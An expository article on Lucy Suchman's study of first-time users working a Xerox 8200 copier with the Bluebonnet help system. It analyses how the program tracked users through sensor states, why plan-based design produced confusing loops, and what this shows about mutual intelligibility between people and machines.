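# Suchman's Copier Help-System Study and Unequal Access to the User's Situation

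## The copier study and the ideas behind it

In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, videotaped people as they used a large photocopier for the first time. A computer attached to the copier displayed instructions one step at a time and moved on when it detected that the users had done something. Its designers called it an "expert help system". In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) compared what the users did and said with what the machine could detect, and found that it had no access to most of what made their behaviour intelligible. The study became a landmark in research on how people use computers. Its central question, which is still relevant, is how well a machine can work out what a person wants when it has only part of the evidence that someone in the room would have.

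### A copier that was too complicated

Suchman trained in anthropology at Berkeley. She recounts in *Consuming Anthropology* that she first worked at PARC in the summer of 1978, as assistant to another anthropologist, Eleanor Wynn, and returned as an intern the next year. She wrote her doctoral dissertation there and submitted it in 1984. Xerox had opened the centre in 1970 for computing research. In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, a reprint of a 1986 conference talk, Suchman (2021) counts roughly 200 computer scientists there, a smaller number of psychologists and linguists, and two anthropologists. Her own laboratory was trying to build machines that could hold a conversation. She thought the project "preposterous" on the face of it, but an excellent opportunity to find out what conversation involves.

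The copier was the Xerox 8200. According to *Readings and Responses* (2006), a chapter in the revised edition of Suchman's book, Xerox had launched this large, feature-rich machine mainly to protect its market position from competitors. Its advertisement showed a figure in a white lab coat telling viewers that they only had to press the green start button. Customers found it harder to use than that, and a delegation of customer service managers travelled from Rochester, New York, to ask PARC for help. The computer scientist Austin Henderson worked on the problem with Suchman. In *Xerox Operability Project*, Henderson (2025) dates the start of their project to December 1980.

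Xerox had a commercial reason to care whether customers could use its copiers. Duguid (2012) explains in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action* that a copier with 100 functions has no edge over a rival with 50 if customers can work only the same three or four on both. Longer instructions threatened to overwhelm people, so the company tried a different idea, that a machine might be able to understand users who could not understand it.

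Copying suited a test of that idea because it leaves so little open. Suchman lists the grounds for optimism. The user wants to get a job done, and the machine's functions limit what the job can be. The steps come in an order that the machine partly enforces, and for each step a designer can say in advance what counts as doing it properly. Chatting with a friend is nothing like this. If a stored plan can stand in for understanding anywhere, it ought to do so at a photocopier, so a failure there counts for more than a failure in open conversation would. (A success would have counted for less.)

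### Two studies and a green button

Accounts of this work tend to conflate two studies. In the earlier one, Suchman began by watching new users in real offices for about 20 hours. They used the same model of copier, but with written instructions only and no help system. The users were visibly confused, and Suchman could not tell what was going wrong either. That persuaded her that she needed video.

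PARC then installed an 8200 of its own. From March to May 1981, by Henderson's dating, people came by appointment with their own copying jobs and thought aloud or worked together on camera. The best-known recording shows Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, and the computational linguist Ron Kaplan trying to make double-sided copies. MIT Technology Review's *Field Work in the Tribal Office* (1998) describes them giving up after an hour with a large pile of single-sided sheets. John Seely Brown, then a laboratory manager at PARC, showed the film to Xerox managers in 1982. One executive, who didn't know who the two men were, said the researchers must have got them "off the loading dock". The recording is often dated 1982, but that is the year of the screenings and of Suchman's first paper on the subject.

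The help system came next. It was presumably Bluebonnet, an "expert coach" that Henderson's timeline lists as the work of the computer scientist Richard Fikes in 1981 and 1982. Suchman videotaped first-time users of the copier with the help system attached, and she used those tapes as the data for her 1985 report. The film of Newell and Kaplan belongs to the earlier set. The hour they lost shows that a copier with written instructions could baffle very clever people, but it is not evidence about whether a computer could follow what its users were doing. Duguid nonetheless moves from discussing the help system to the Newell film as though the film had tested the system. Malone, in *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, likewise describes a single project, dated 1983, in which customers' complaints led directly to filming people at the coaching screens.

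The copiers Suchman studied already had a big green start button, PARC staff wrote in UX Magazine, correcting the story that engineers invented it after watching her film. When a *Business Week* reporter asked about the story in 2005, Suchman replied that her contribution was "rather to question the green button's efficacy", as she recounts in *Anthropology as ‘Brand’* (2007). She argued that the button masked the labour of getting to know an unfamiliar machine, and that no improvement to the interface would ever remove that labour. (The same reply puts the copier's release in the late 1980s, which must be a slip, since PARC had one in 1981.) According to MIT Technology Review, the films did influence the error displays of later copiers. A picture of where the trouble lay replaced flashing codes that users had to look up on flip cards, and the friendlier design helped cut the average time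 for clearing a paper jam from 28 minutes to under one.

### What it takes to understand each other

Suchman's explanation of what was missing at the copier starts with *mutual intelligibility*, the state in which each party to an interaction can make sense of what the other is doing and saying. For example, when a customer asks, "Have you got coffee to go?" and gets the reply, "Milk and sugar?", both people understand that the answer is yes, even though neither has said so.

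They manage this with the help of the *situation*. Suchman uses the word for all the resources a party has for conveying the meaning of its own actions and interpreting the other's, including more than the surroundings. Suppose two people are putting together an air compressor and one of them mentions "the screw". The words could refer to any screw on the bench, but the other person can tell which one is meant because it sits on the flywheel in front of them, or because they loosened it a minute ago. Someone who came in late, or who was listening by telephone, would have fewer of these resources and might well pick the wrong screw.

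*Repair* means noticing and fixing misunderstandings. If someone counting aloud says "eleven" instead of "seven", a listener who asks "Eleven?" shows both that there is an error and where it is. "Huh?" leaves the speaker to find it. Sometimes the speaker notices the problem unprompted. In a medical interview that Suchman quotes, a doctor asks about palpitations, and the patient says there is no pain in the feet, though they swell sometimes. The doctor realises from this answer that the patient has misunderstood the word, and explains that palpitations concern the heart. If the doctor had let it pass, the conversation could have continued without the patient knowing that anything was wrong.

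In later research on conversation, *grounding* is the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. A man ordering paint by telephone, for example, hears a price, repeats it ("Three nineteen is it"), gets a "Yeah", and only then asks about the size of the tube. Often a murmur such as "uh huh" is enough. Suchman, following the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, explains that it can signal understanding because the listener had a chance to ask for clarification and didn't take it. The murmur is good evidence only because a confused listener could have spoken up. The copier's users took each new instruction as a similar sign that all was well, though they had much less evidence for thinking so.

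### Recognising a plan, or working it out together

The prevailing explanation of mutual intelligibility in artificial intelligence at the time was that people act by carrying out plans, and understand one another by recognising which plan each person is carrying out. *Plan recognition* means inferring what someone intends by matching their actions to a stored plan. Shared conventions and common knowledge of typical situations make the match possible. For example, a shopper with flour, eggs, sugar and candles in the basket is probably going to bake a birthday cake.

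Drawing on sociology, Suchman argued instead that people build understanding together as they interact, using circumstances accessible to both, and that they notice and repair differences in understanding as these arise. Plans have a smaller role in this account. A shopping list, for example, specifies the intended result of a shopping trip, but the shopper still has to work out which aisle to take first and how to choose between two brands of butter.

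Suchman and the planning researchers agreed that people can interpret any behaviour in indefinitely many ways, and can act on any intention in indefinitely many ways. They disagreed about what narrows the possibilities. Planning researchers thought it was a plan that exists before the action, an idea with great practical appeal because a programmer can write the plan down. Suchman looked instead to the particular circumstances, including the chance to ask for clarification.

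Research on instruction gives her some support. In a 1982 study by Burke that she cites, instructors told novices how to assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, they started with minimal descriptions and watched to see whether these were enough. By telephone, they listened for confirmations instead. When they had no contact with the novice, as on audio tape, they tended to over-explain, apparently to prevent problems they would not be there to fix. Whether instructor and novice could interact mattered more than whether the instructor spoke or wrote. But this is evidence about how people teach, and a machine with a good enough plan might conceivably succeed without teaching the way they do.

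Suchman writes that even when everything goes according to plan, someone has to fit the plan to the circumstances, and the plan cannot fully specify how. Some critics have read her as making a claim that is easier to refute, that people don't use plans. Duguid names Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon among those who took "situated action", her term for action as it unfolds in actual circumstances, to be an alternative to planning. A study of one copier could not settle whether fitting plans to circumstances is a permanent obstacle for machines or was a limit of 1980s technology. In 2021 Suchman still regarded the problem as unsolved and saw "notably little progress" towards machines capable of social interaction, though she was writing before chat assistants built on large language models came into wide public use.

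### The tapes and the four columns

Suchman described her set-up as "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation". She chose tasks that had given new users trouble in practice, then left people entirely on their own with the machine. One task was to make two-sided copies of a bound document, for which users first had to produce an unbound master copy. She wanted first-time users because the designers meant the system to be self-explanatory to people with no introduction to it. She also thought that practice hides the work of understanding, since proficient users no longer have to wonder, for example, what a "registration guide" is.

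In some sessions two newcomers worked together. Suchman did not require this, but she encouraged it because partners have to tell each other what they think is going on, what they have already done and why they should try one thing over another. This gives them their own reasons to talk, whereas a lone subject told to think aloud talks for the researcher's benefit. However, some of the partners' talk serves the partnership, and a person working alone might reason differently. Suchman acknowledged that she had deliberately set this aspect of collaboration aside.

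She also refused to fix a coding scheme, a list of categories for sorting what happens on a tape, in advance. To write one, a researcher would already have to know what kinds of action there are to find, and she thought nobody did. She and her colleagues could rewatch the same moments on video before deciding what they were looking at.

Suchman developed a *four-column framework* to organise the transcripts. The first two columns list the user's actions, divided into those the machine could not detect and those it could. The other two list the machine's effects that the user could see and the designer's rationale for them. The row below condenses a moment from a session that went well. Two users have just reached an instruction to pull a latch and lift the document handler, a large hinged part of the copier.

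| User actions the machine could not detect | User actions the machine could detect | Machine effects the user could see | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user reads the instruction aloud and points to the latch. The other struggles with it. They go over the wording again, look at the picture, and realise that "the whole thing" lifts. | They raise the document handler. | The screen changes to a new display. | Give instructions for placing the document and closing the cover. |

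Anyone watching would have known that the pair were struggling with the phrase "lift up to the left", and could have told them which part to lift. The copier registered only that the handler went up, as it would have if the pair had understood at once or had raised the handler by accident. Suchman compared this to viewing the user's behaviour through a keyhole.

The machine could detect more than button presses, though, including physical actions such as raising the handler or closing a cover, and selections on the screen. The users' access was also limited. They saw the display change but had to guess why a particular display appeared at that moment, because the reason lay in the program. The framework therefore records an *asymmetry of access*, meaning that the user and the machine can observe different parts of the situation and neither can observe all of it.

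Only the researcher had all four columns in front of her, and this is the method's strength. If Suchman could tell from the tape what the users were trying to do, then their talk and movements contained evidence of it that did not reach the machine. A machine with a microphone and a camera might still have been unable to interpret that evidence. The copier lacked much of both the access to the situation and the ability to interpret it. Suchman's analysis also doesn't necessarily show what a bystander would have noticed, because she could replay the tape and knew the design behind the displays. In the offices, where she had neither advantage, she had been as confused as the users.

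The tapes cannot show how often such trouble occurs. The corpus was small and covered one machine and one help system, every user was a novice, and Suchman had picked the tasks because they caused difficulty. There was also no comparison group, so nobody can say whether the same people would have done better with a printed manual or a human coach, or worse with no help. The 1981 sessions cannot serve as a comparison because those users brought their own jobs. Suchman also used no coding scheme, so a second analyst would have no fixed categories to apply to the same tapes to see whether the results agreed. She printed long stretches of transcript, so readers can dispute her interpretation of an episode, but they cannot check how she chose the episodes.

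## How the help system followed its users

The help system that Suchman filmed was almost certainly Bluebonnet or a version of it. In *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System*, his slides for a talk that February, Fikes (1983) credits Suchman and Henderson's analysis of "naive users" as the basis of the design. One slide gives a twelve-step procedure for copying a bound document. Suchman prints six steps for the same job, and they match Fikes's first six in order and nearly in wording. His other six cover later pages and emptying the copier.

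The program's source code also matches. In planning code last edited in July 1983, Xerox PARC (1983) included the sentence "The first page to be copied is on the glass", which also appears on one of the displays that Suchman reproduces. Some small details differ, such as the label for the latch that users have to pull, which is "LIFT" in the code and "bound document aid" on her display. Xerox PARC (1985) was also still revising the planning code in January 1985. The slides and code are therefore a good guide to the method, but the version on the tapes may have differed in some details.

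### From a form to a plan

A session began with a form on the screen. Users described the original, including whether it was bound and whether its paper was of standard size and thickness. They also entered how many copies they wanted and whether to staple them, print on both sides or reduce the images. They could answer in any order and change their answers.

The program was meant to let people describe what they had and what they wanted without knowing how the copier worked. In one example from Fikes's one-page summary, *Bluebonnet*, it asked "Copies on standard paper?" where the copier's own panel required a choice between the top and bottom paper trays. The program also skipped questions that made no sense for the job and worked out further facts from the answers, using rules that Fikes lists in *Main Points in Bluebonnet Demo*. Copies of more than 35 sheets, for instance, are too thick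 to staple, and a one-sided original of more than 50 pages is too thick for the automatic feeder. If someone asked for something the copier could not do, such as stapling uncollated copies, the program explained the limit and suggested a change.

The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets, which its document handler fed in automatically. A book or journal had to be copied one page at a time on a glass plate underneath the handler, an arrangement Xerox called the Bound Document Aid. To make two-sided copies of a journal, the user therefore had to make an unbound master copy first, then feed it through the handler as if it were the original. Xerox PARC's planning code builds this job from two separate plans, with an instruction between them to treat the copy just made as the original.

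Once the form had determined a plan, the designers in effect attributed that plan to the user. According to Suchman, they reasoned that the user must be carrying out the plan because the system presented it as instructions and the user was following them. This is an unusually easy kind of plan recognition, because the user has already specified the goal and the program only has to work out how far along the user is. Fikes was well placed to attempt it because he had developed STRIPS, an early planning program, with Nils Nilsson in 1971.

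An interactive machine can try to stay relevant by predicting what its user will do, or by responding to what the user actually does. Suchman says the designers tried to get the effect of responding by predicting. The final instruction on each display called for an action whose effect the copier could detect, and that effect brought up the next display. For example, one display instructed users to place the original face down on the glass, centred over a guide, and then slide the document cover over it. The copier detected only the movement of the cover, but the next display seemed to confirm that the user had done every step correctly.

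The designers also tried to predict users' questions, and most displays included a reason for the action or a picture of the part. Sometimes this worked by luck. One user was reading about the Bound Document Aid and had begun to ask where it was when the screen changed to a picture of it. The screen changed because the program had just finished setting the control panel, not because of the question. Another user, who had to put copies in the top paper tray, turned to the screen and asked, "How do you do that?" The display gave the tray's location. The user's partner read this out, turned to the tray and found that it lifted.

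### What the copier could register

The system had access to many *detectable states*, conditions of the copier that its sensors or screen could register. Fikes counts 93 fields in the machine state. Most of them appear in the monitoring code, the part of the program that tracked a job in progress (Xerox PARC, 1983). They cover whether the document handler is up or down, whether the document cover and various doors are open, whether there is paper in the handler or the output tray, which settings are active, and whether the copier is ready or printing. The program also received the user's selections on the screen, which during a job were Start, Stop, Help and Change Task Description.

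The system had less information about its users than its 93 fields suggest. Many of the fields describe the inside of the copier, such as the switches that detect paper jams and the temperature of the fuser, which bonds the toner to the page. Others give the state of a setting and the state of its button separately. Far fewer concern what a user does during a job.

The system had no access to what users said, where they looked or what they pointed at. It could not read the marks on a page, so it had no way of telling whether a copy had come out right. It could detect paper in the document handler, but it could not tell whether anything was lying on the glass. The designers filled such gaps with assumptions, and Xerox PARC's planning code attaches them to particular states of the copier:

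| Detectable state | Assumption written into the program | What the copier could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Document cover closed | The first page to be copied is on the glass | Whether anything is on the glass |
| Document handler lowered after copying from the glass | Copies of all the originals have been made | Whether any pages are still uncopied |
| Paper in the document handler | The document to be copied is in the handler | Which document it is |
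| "Add paper" light off | The paper for the copies is in the top tray | Whether it is the paper the user wanted |

To their credit, the designers disclosed these assumptions. Several displays stated the relevant assumption under the heading "Assumptions", so an attentive user could spot a false one. But users had no option to report it. They could ask for help with the current step, revise the description of the job, or do something physical to the copier and see whether the display changed.

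### Working backwards through the procedure

The program did not simply go through its instructions from first to last. It began at the end of the procedure and worked backwards to find out what still needed doing. Suchman's six steps for copying the first page of a bound document are enough to show how:

| Step | What the program does | What must already be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the control panel | Nothing |
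| 2 | Tells the user to raise the document handler | Nothing |
| 3 | Tells the user to place the original on the glass and close the document cover | Nothing |
| 4 | Gets the copier into its ready state | Nothing |
| 5 | Tells the user to press Start | Panel set (step 1), handler raised (step 2), cover closed (step 3), copier ready (step 4) |
| 6 | Completes the printing | Copier printing (step 5) |

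(Fikes makes the raised handler a requirement of step 3 instead of step 5, which makes no difference to the episodes below.)

Suppose a user has just finished the form, and the copier is idle with its handler down and its document cover open. The program starts at step 6, which requires the copier to be printing. It isn't, so the program goes back to step 5, which would start the printing, and checks that step's requirements in order. The panel is not set, so the program goes to step 1 and sets it.

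That changes the state of the copier, and the program starts again from step 6. The copier still isn't printing. At step 5 the panel now passes the check, but the handler is down, so the program goes to step 2 and displays the instruction to raise it. When the user raises the handler, the program starts from step 6 again, finds the document cover open, and displays step 3. When the user closes the cover, all the requirements of step 5 are met if the copier is ready, and the program displays the instruction to press Start.

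According to Xerox PARC's monitoring code, the program saved a snapshot of the copier's state before displaying an instruction, then read the state repeatedly, with no time limit, until something differed from the snapshot. The readings would have been the same whether the user was puzzling over the screen or had walked away.

Unlike a fixed sequence, working backwards let users do things out of order, or before the instruction appeared, and the program would skip what they had already done. If they undid something, the program would detect the unmet requirement and repeat the instruction, although this caused trouble when users closed the wrong cover. Working backwards also saved the designers work. Fikes points out in his notes that they didn't have to determine every situation that might arise after each step. They only had to specify what each step required and which earlier step would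 supply it.

### When the method worked

Suchman follows one pair of users, the two who struggled with the latch, through four episodes. They wanted two-sided copies of a journal. The method succeeds twice and then fails.

In the first episode, the users raised the handler and began placing the journal on the glass. One of them wondered what a registration guide was and decided it was "this line thingy here". Before they found the document cover, they closed the whole handler by mistake. The system detected that the handler was down again and returned to the instruction to raise it, but it could not detect that they had closed it by mistake. In the end, moving the handler and the cover and selecting Start was enough to get the copying started.

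They were enough partly because the pair supplied their own help, whereas a person working alone would have had only the display. One of them read the instructions aloud, watched her partner try to follow them, and offered to read them again when her partner hesitated. Suchman observes that the reader did expertly what the system was designed to do, breaking up the instructions and timing them to fit her partner's progress.

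The pair then discovered that their original was larger than standard paper. They returned to the form, asked for a reduction and told the system to proceed. One of them predicted that "a little start box" would come up, and it did. The program reset the panel for the new job, then checked the remaining requirements of step 5. Because the handler was already up, the cover was closed and the copier was ready, the program went straight to Start without repeating the instructions for raising the handler and placing the document.

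A helpful person would also have skipped those instructions, but because they remembered that the journal was already in place. The program had no record of the first attempt and no way to detect the journal. If the pair had removed it and closed the cover again, the program would still have displayed the instruction to press Start. The users had no reason to suspect this. The system had displayed all the instructions the first time, and Suchman takes the users' failure to notice the difference as a sign of success.

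### The master copy that left no trace

Later the pair completed their unbound master and went on to make the two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order. The copier had no access to the print on the page, so nothing in its state indicated a problem. The users decided to try again and left the form unchanged, since they were still trying to make two-sided copies of a bound document.

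This time the system instructed them to raise the document handler, as it would for someone who had not copied anything yet. The pair expected it to move past this step, and one said that it would continue "after it realizes that we've done all that". Their expectation was reasonable, because the system had skipped the completed steps when they asked for the reduction.

The difference was the state of the copier. During the reduction job, the raised handler and closed cover happened to preserve the results of the pair's actions. Finishing the master had removed that evidence, because the procedure ends with the user opening the cover to take out the last page and lowering the handler. Only a stack of paper remained, and no sensor could identify it as a master copy. The program checked the requirements for copying from the glass, found that the handler was down, and displayed the instruction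 to raise it.

The form didn't help either, because "two-sided copies of a bound document" still correctly described the whole errand, but the users now had to make two-sided copies from loose sheets. Suchman argues more generally that a statement of intent always belongs to some larger purpose and contains smaller ones, so it can be true of the whole task but wrong about the current step.

The users had said aloud that they had finished this part of the job, but a microphone alone would not have solved the problem. One of them said, "We've made our bound copies", when they had made the unbound ones. A partner who had been there would have understood what the speaker meant, but a machine that took the words literally would not have.

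After eight seconds with no change on the screen, one of the pair suggested revising the task description. They went back to the form, decided not to change anything, and proceeded. The same instruction came up again, and one of them asked, "How do we skip this then?"

The other user proposed faking the step by lifting the handler and putting it down again, saying, "Maybe it'll think we're done." When she lifted it, the system moved on to the instruction for placing a document and closing the document cover. When she lowered it without having closed the cover underneath, the system went back to the instruction to raise it, because the procedure still required a raised handler.

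Suchman notes that the trick failed only in the execution, and that opening and closing the document cover would have had the desired effect. The system could not detect whether there was anything on the glass. But going by the 1983 code, opening and closing the cover would only have brought the pair to the Start instruction for the master copy. The program seems to have required at least one page to be copied from the glass before it would go on to the second plan, so they would probably also have had to copy the empty glass.

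They finally succeeded by changing an answer on the form. One of them realised that the system was still giving instructions for copying a bound document, and suggested they "erase that thing" and answer no to the question of whether it was bound. "Not anymore", the other agreed. The system now gave instructions for making two-sided copies from an unbound document, which was what they wanted to do. They could have made this change the first time they returned to the form, but nothing there indicated that "it" could now mean the stack they had just made instead of the journal they had started with.

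The users also could not see which requirement had failed, so they had to work it out by trial and error. Xerox PARC's programmers had written a feature that might have helped. It would have added a list under the words "We are now" showing which goals the current step served, for instance that opening the handler would enable the user to position the first page. The feature is switched off in the July 1983 code and does not appear on the displays that Suchman reproduces.

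### What the program remembered

Suchman writes that the pair's situation depended on a history "of which the system has no record". That is right about this episode, but the system did keep some history. Fikes lists four progress flags, which are markers that the program sets when something has happened:

- *FirstPageCopied* records that the copier has copied the first page of a bound document.
- *CopiesMade* records that a round of printing has finished.
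- *Pass1Done* records that the first of two passes is complete, such as the one that prints the back sides of two-sided copies.
- *PlanIntroduced* records that the program has shown its introduction to the plan.

The July 1983 code has another flag, *MasterMade*, which seems to be what the pair needed. The program set this flag after completing the unbound copy and used it to decide whether to go on to the final copies. Fikes's February slide does not include the flag, so the version on the tapes may have lacked it.

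The flag would probably have made no difference. Xerox PARC's monitoring code created a new record each time it began a plan, and every return to the form followed by "Proceed" began a plan. The flags therefore tracked progress within one attempt and disappeared at the start of the next. Xerox PARC (1984) later changed the record so that other parts of the program could use it. It is unclear whether the record then lasted from one attempt to the next, but when the pair tried again, the system treated the master as still to be made.

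The flags also recorded what the copier had done, regardless of whether the result was good. The program set *CopiesMade* when printing ended without an error such as a jam, even if the copies had their pages in the wrong order.

Keeping the flags for longer would have fixed this case but caused errors in others. If the program had remembered the master and the next person had a different book to copy, it would have skipped the master copy that person needed. The copier could not detect whether the same two people were trying again or a stranger was starting afresh, so clearing the record was a sensible default. A question on the form about whether the user had already made an unbound copy would have separated the two cases. The designers could easily have added one after watching this tape, but to handle the rest they would have had to foresee, or film, every other way a second attempt might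 differ from a first.

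## Users who closed the wrong cover

Besides the pair who struggled with the latch, at least two other pairs in the transcripts Suchman printed lowered the whole document handler when they were supposed to close the document cover. The copier had sensors for both parts, but the display it showed in response made the mistake harder to notice.

### The handler and the cover

A newcomer could reasonably have called two parts of the copier a cover. The document handler was the large hinged part that users had just lifted, and the document cover was underneath it and slid sideways over the glass. The instruction on the display referred to the document cover: "Slide the document cover left over your original until it latches." The display also included an explanation that the cover shielded the user's eyes from the copier's lights, and a note beside the instruction on how to grasp the cover and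 slide it.

The users still couldn't tell which part was the document cover. One of the latch pair checked the diagram and decided that it showed the whole handler. In another pair, one user leaned over to look inside the machine while the other pulled on a feeder belt, which gave a little. The belt was evidently the wrong part, so the second user pointed to the whole assembly and asked, "This would be the document cover, isn't it?" The first replied by reading out the sentence about the eye shield. Suchman points out that the designer had expected users to ask why they should close the cover, but these users wanted to know what the cover was. Knowing the reason didn't help them choose, since lowering the whole handler would presumably have blocked the light too.

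All three pairs lowered the handler. The program always went back to an unmet requirement, so when it detected that the handler was down, it displayed the earlier instruction to pull the latch and raise it. This is a *loop*, a return to an earlier instruction because the user's action undid a completed step. Users who raised the handler would see the instruction about the document cover again, and the loop would repeat if they made the same mistake.

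The users were also unlucky. Lowering the handler was the most tempting mistake, and Suchman notes that it was the only wrong action that would have changed the display at that point, so it seemed to work. If they had settled on the feeder belt, nothing would have happened, and they would probably have started to doubt their choice.

### What users expected from a response

Suchman identifies three expectations that the users brought with them from conversation:

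- A new instruction confirms that the last action was right.
- Silence means that the last action is incomplete.
- A repeated instruction means that the user should do the action again, or fix something about the way they did it.

These expectations often worked. One pair, told to remove their copies from the output tray, took the originals out of the document handler instead. When the screen hadn't changed after 15 seconds, they correctly took this as a sign that they hadn't yet followed the instruction. They reread it, noticed the words "output tray", and found the tray in the picture.

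In the loop, the first expectation misled the latch pair most. One of them began to lower the handler, then hesitated, saying, "it said left, though". The other read out the note about grasping the cover and sliding it firmly to the left. They lowered the handler anyway, the display changed, and one of them concluded that they must have done it. The other wasn't so sure: "I didn't slide anything firmly to the left, I just banged it down." Then she laughed, and her partner said, "Okay." They had good evidence that the action didn't match the instruction, but they gave more weight to the change on the screen. The display didn't indicate that they had already seen it, and because they expected a next step, they assumed this was it.

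The expectation about silence misled users less directly. Lowering the handler had produced a response, so by this standard the action was complete. The copier then did nothing, and the old instruction stayed on the screen, because the display would not change until they raised the handler again. The pair who had tried the feeder belt reread the instruction and decided they had already followed it. "Okay, are we ready?" one of them asked. After a pause, she concluded that the copier would do the next step: "Oh, it's supposed to do it by itself." When nothing happened for a while longer, the pair began to suspect, correctly, that something was missing, but they looked for it in the same way they had followed the instruction the first time.

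The third expectation failed because it left out a possibility. Suchman distinguishes three things that a repeated instruction might mean, and people and the copier had only one of them in common:

| What a repeated instruction might mean | Between people | On the copier |
|---|---|---|
| Do the action again, for instance with the next page | Yes | Yes |
| The attempt failed and needs fixing | Yes | No |
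| The last action undid an earlier step | No | Yes |

Users who recognised a repeat therefore had two familiar explanations, both of which were wrong in the loop. The first was plausible because copying a bound document did involve repeating some steps for every page.

### Why people don't get into this loop

When people give someone an instruction and get a response, they normally move on or explain what was wrong with the response. If the instruction seems to have been misunderstood, they try different words or add detail. They rarely repeat it word for word unless they think the other person didn't hear it. According to Suchman, people may even find out more exactly what they meant by seeing how the other person responded. The copier's program could only show the same display again, with the wording the users had already misunderstood.

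Suchman's closest human parallel is a bad telephone line, a case she takes from Schegloff. Each person says "hello" to check that the other is there. But "hello" can be either a call for an answer or the answer itself, and neither person can tell which they have just heard, so the hellos may continue for some time. Usually one of them ends this by asking "Can you hear me?", which can only be a question, so whatever follows must be the reply. The copier's users had a similar problem, because the same display could be a next step or a step back, but they had no equivalent question to ask.

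Suchman states without qualification that this kind of repetition does not occur in human interaction, which seems slightly too strong. People do send each other back a step, as when someone assembling a shelf hears, "No, take that screw out again." But the speaker normally makes it clear that this is a correction, whereas users in the copier's loop got the instruction to go back with no sign that it was one.

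### "We did that"

Another pair did recognise the repeat. One had told the other to "just push it down", and when the handler was down they turned to the screen and began to read about the latch. "Oh, we already did that," one said. Seven seconds later, one of them asked, "Now what do we do?"

The users went through the display again, answering it phrase by phrase. They had pulled the latch and raised the handler, and said "We did that" of each. The second user said it again when she came to the part about lifting. Suchman observes that when somebody repeats a request people have already carried out, they can either say they have done it or demonstrate it by doing it again. Face to face, they generally say so first, which is less work, and demonstrate only if that isn't enough. With the copier, saying so was never enough, because the system had access only to actions. Suchman counts discovering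 this as part of learning to use the system.

An on-screen option for reporting a completed step might have made things worse. When the users said "We did that", they had raised the handler but had since lowered it. If the program had accepted their claim and skipped the instruction, it would have continued with the handler down and the document cover still open. A person standing beside the copier would have understood from the same words that the users didn't realise they had undone the step. A good reply would have been "You've closed it again." To produce it, a machine would have had to compare what the users believed with the state of the copier, which is harder than recognising the words.

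When their assertions had no effect, the pair selected "Change Task Description", one of the options on the screen, which brought back the form. One of them said that they had already done that too, and the other wondered whether they had to fill it in again to copy the next page. Suchman infers from their surprise that they were looking for the next instruction and had not meant to go back to the form.

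They tried Help. The display asked them to select the question on the form they wanted help with, such as whether the original was bound, but they wanted to know why the form had come back and how to get out of the loop. One still objected that they had answered everything already. "Well, maybe not for this page," said the other. They had now explained the repeat as an extra step in the procedure, which left them further from the actual mistake than when they first noticed that something was wrong.

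### Crediting the copier with sight

The pair who had waited for the copier to carry on "by itself" later came up with a more elaborate explanation. The screen still showed the instruction to release the handler. One of them correctly pointed out the handler and the latch, and the other asked, "But why does it want it to release it?"

The answer was on the display, in brackets after the instruction: raising the handler would "enable placement of the bound document on the glass". The designers had written this reason for anyone who reached that step. The user who had asked took it as a comment on her own document and concluded, "so we don't have that on the glass like it's supposed to be." The system could not detect a document on the glass. As Suchman points out, the user's reading credited it with the ability to tell how the document was lying there and to notice that something was wrong.

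The user's theory was wrong but sensible. She had asked about her own situation, so she took the answer to be about it too. If a person had watched her put the journal down and then told her to lift the handler again so that she could place the document, she would have been right to check the journal's position. The theory also explained the loop, since a machine that could see a badly placed journal might well repeat the instruction until somebody moved it. Acting on the theory could also have helped the pair get out of the loop. They would have had to raise the handler to move the journal, which would have brought back the instruction about the document cover and given them another chance to read it. The printed transcripts do not show whether they got out this way.

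In her 1986 talk, Suchman connects the habit of finding sense in a machine's output with ELIZA, a family of conversation programs that Joseph Weizenbaum developed at MIT in the 1960s. Some people reportedly typed to ELIZA thinking they had reached a colleague, and didn't notice the difference for some time. Weizenbaum worried that users credited the program with an understanding that its mechanism did not justify. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel described a similar process among students who asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions and found coherent advice in the answers, even though the answers were random.

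The users were usually right to look for a reason behind the copier's displays, which were not random. But because the pair assumed the copier could see, they suspected that the journal was in the wrong position, when they had actually closed the wrong cover over it.

### How they got out

When the latch pair recognised that they were reading about the latch again, one of them said that they had already done it, and her partner agreed. They decided to "do it again" to demonstrate this, which got them out of the loop. They raised the handler, and the display about placing the original came back. They ticked off the first part as done, but this time they stopped at the document cover. One reread the note, which said to "slide it firmly to the left", while the other searched inside the machine. "Oh, here's the document cover!" she said. They closed it, and the instruction to press Start appeared.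 "We don't have to close this big thing," one of them realised, and they worked out that they had been closing the Bound Document Aid instead of the document cover.

Suchman explains that repeating an action often exposes a misunderstanding, because people see the same things differently the second time. The word "slide" in the instructions was the decisive clue, and it had been there from the start. The hinged handler comes down instead of sliding, and one of the pair had noticed this mismatch before they first lowered it. The other pair discovered their mistake in the same way. One of them remarked, "You know it says 'slide'," and found the cover. By Suchman's numbering, this was more than 350 lines of transcript after they had first wondered which part was the cover.

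The wording of the display helped, but the users had to notice the problem, identify it and fix it themselves, and the program handled their second attempt exactly like their first. Suchman writes that breakdowns that would be trivial to repair face to face become "fatal" between a person and a machine. The loop was less serious than that, since at least two of the three pairs recovered, though slowly.

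Weizenbaum had identified part of the difficulty twenty years earlier, in a passage that Suchman quotes. ELIZA worked by concealing its lack of understanding. Weizenbaum argued that it would have to reveal where it had misunderstood its users before they could correct it. The help system's displays had a similar weakness, because they looked the same whether the users had done everything right or had just undone their own work.

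Unlike the finished master copy, this mistake left a trace in the sensor readings, so the designers could have improved the program's response without adding sensors. The program chose each display by checking the copier's current state, and a lowered handler with an open document cover looked the same as at the start of a job. But the sensors had registered the handler up and then down, and between those readings the program had displayed an instruction to close the document cover. A rule that compared the two readings could have treated this sequence as a sign that somebody had closed the wrong part. A line explaining that the document cover was the sliding part underneath would probably have ended the loop on the first round, and anyone who had lowered the handler on purpose could have ignored it.

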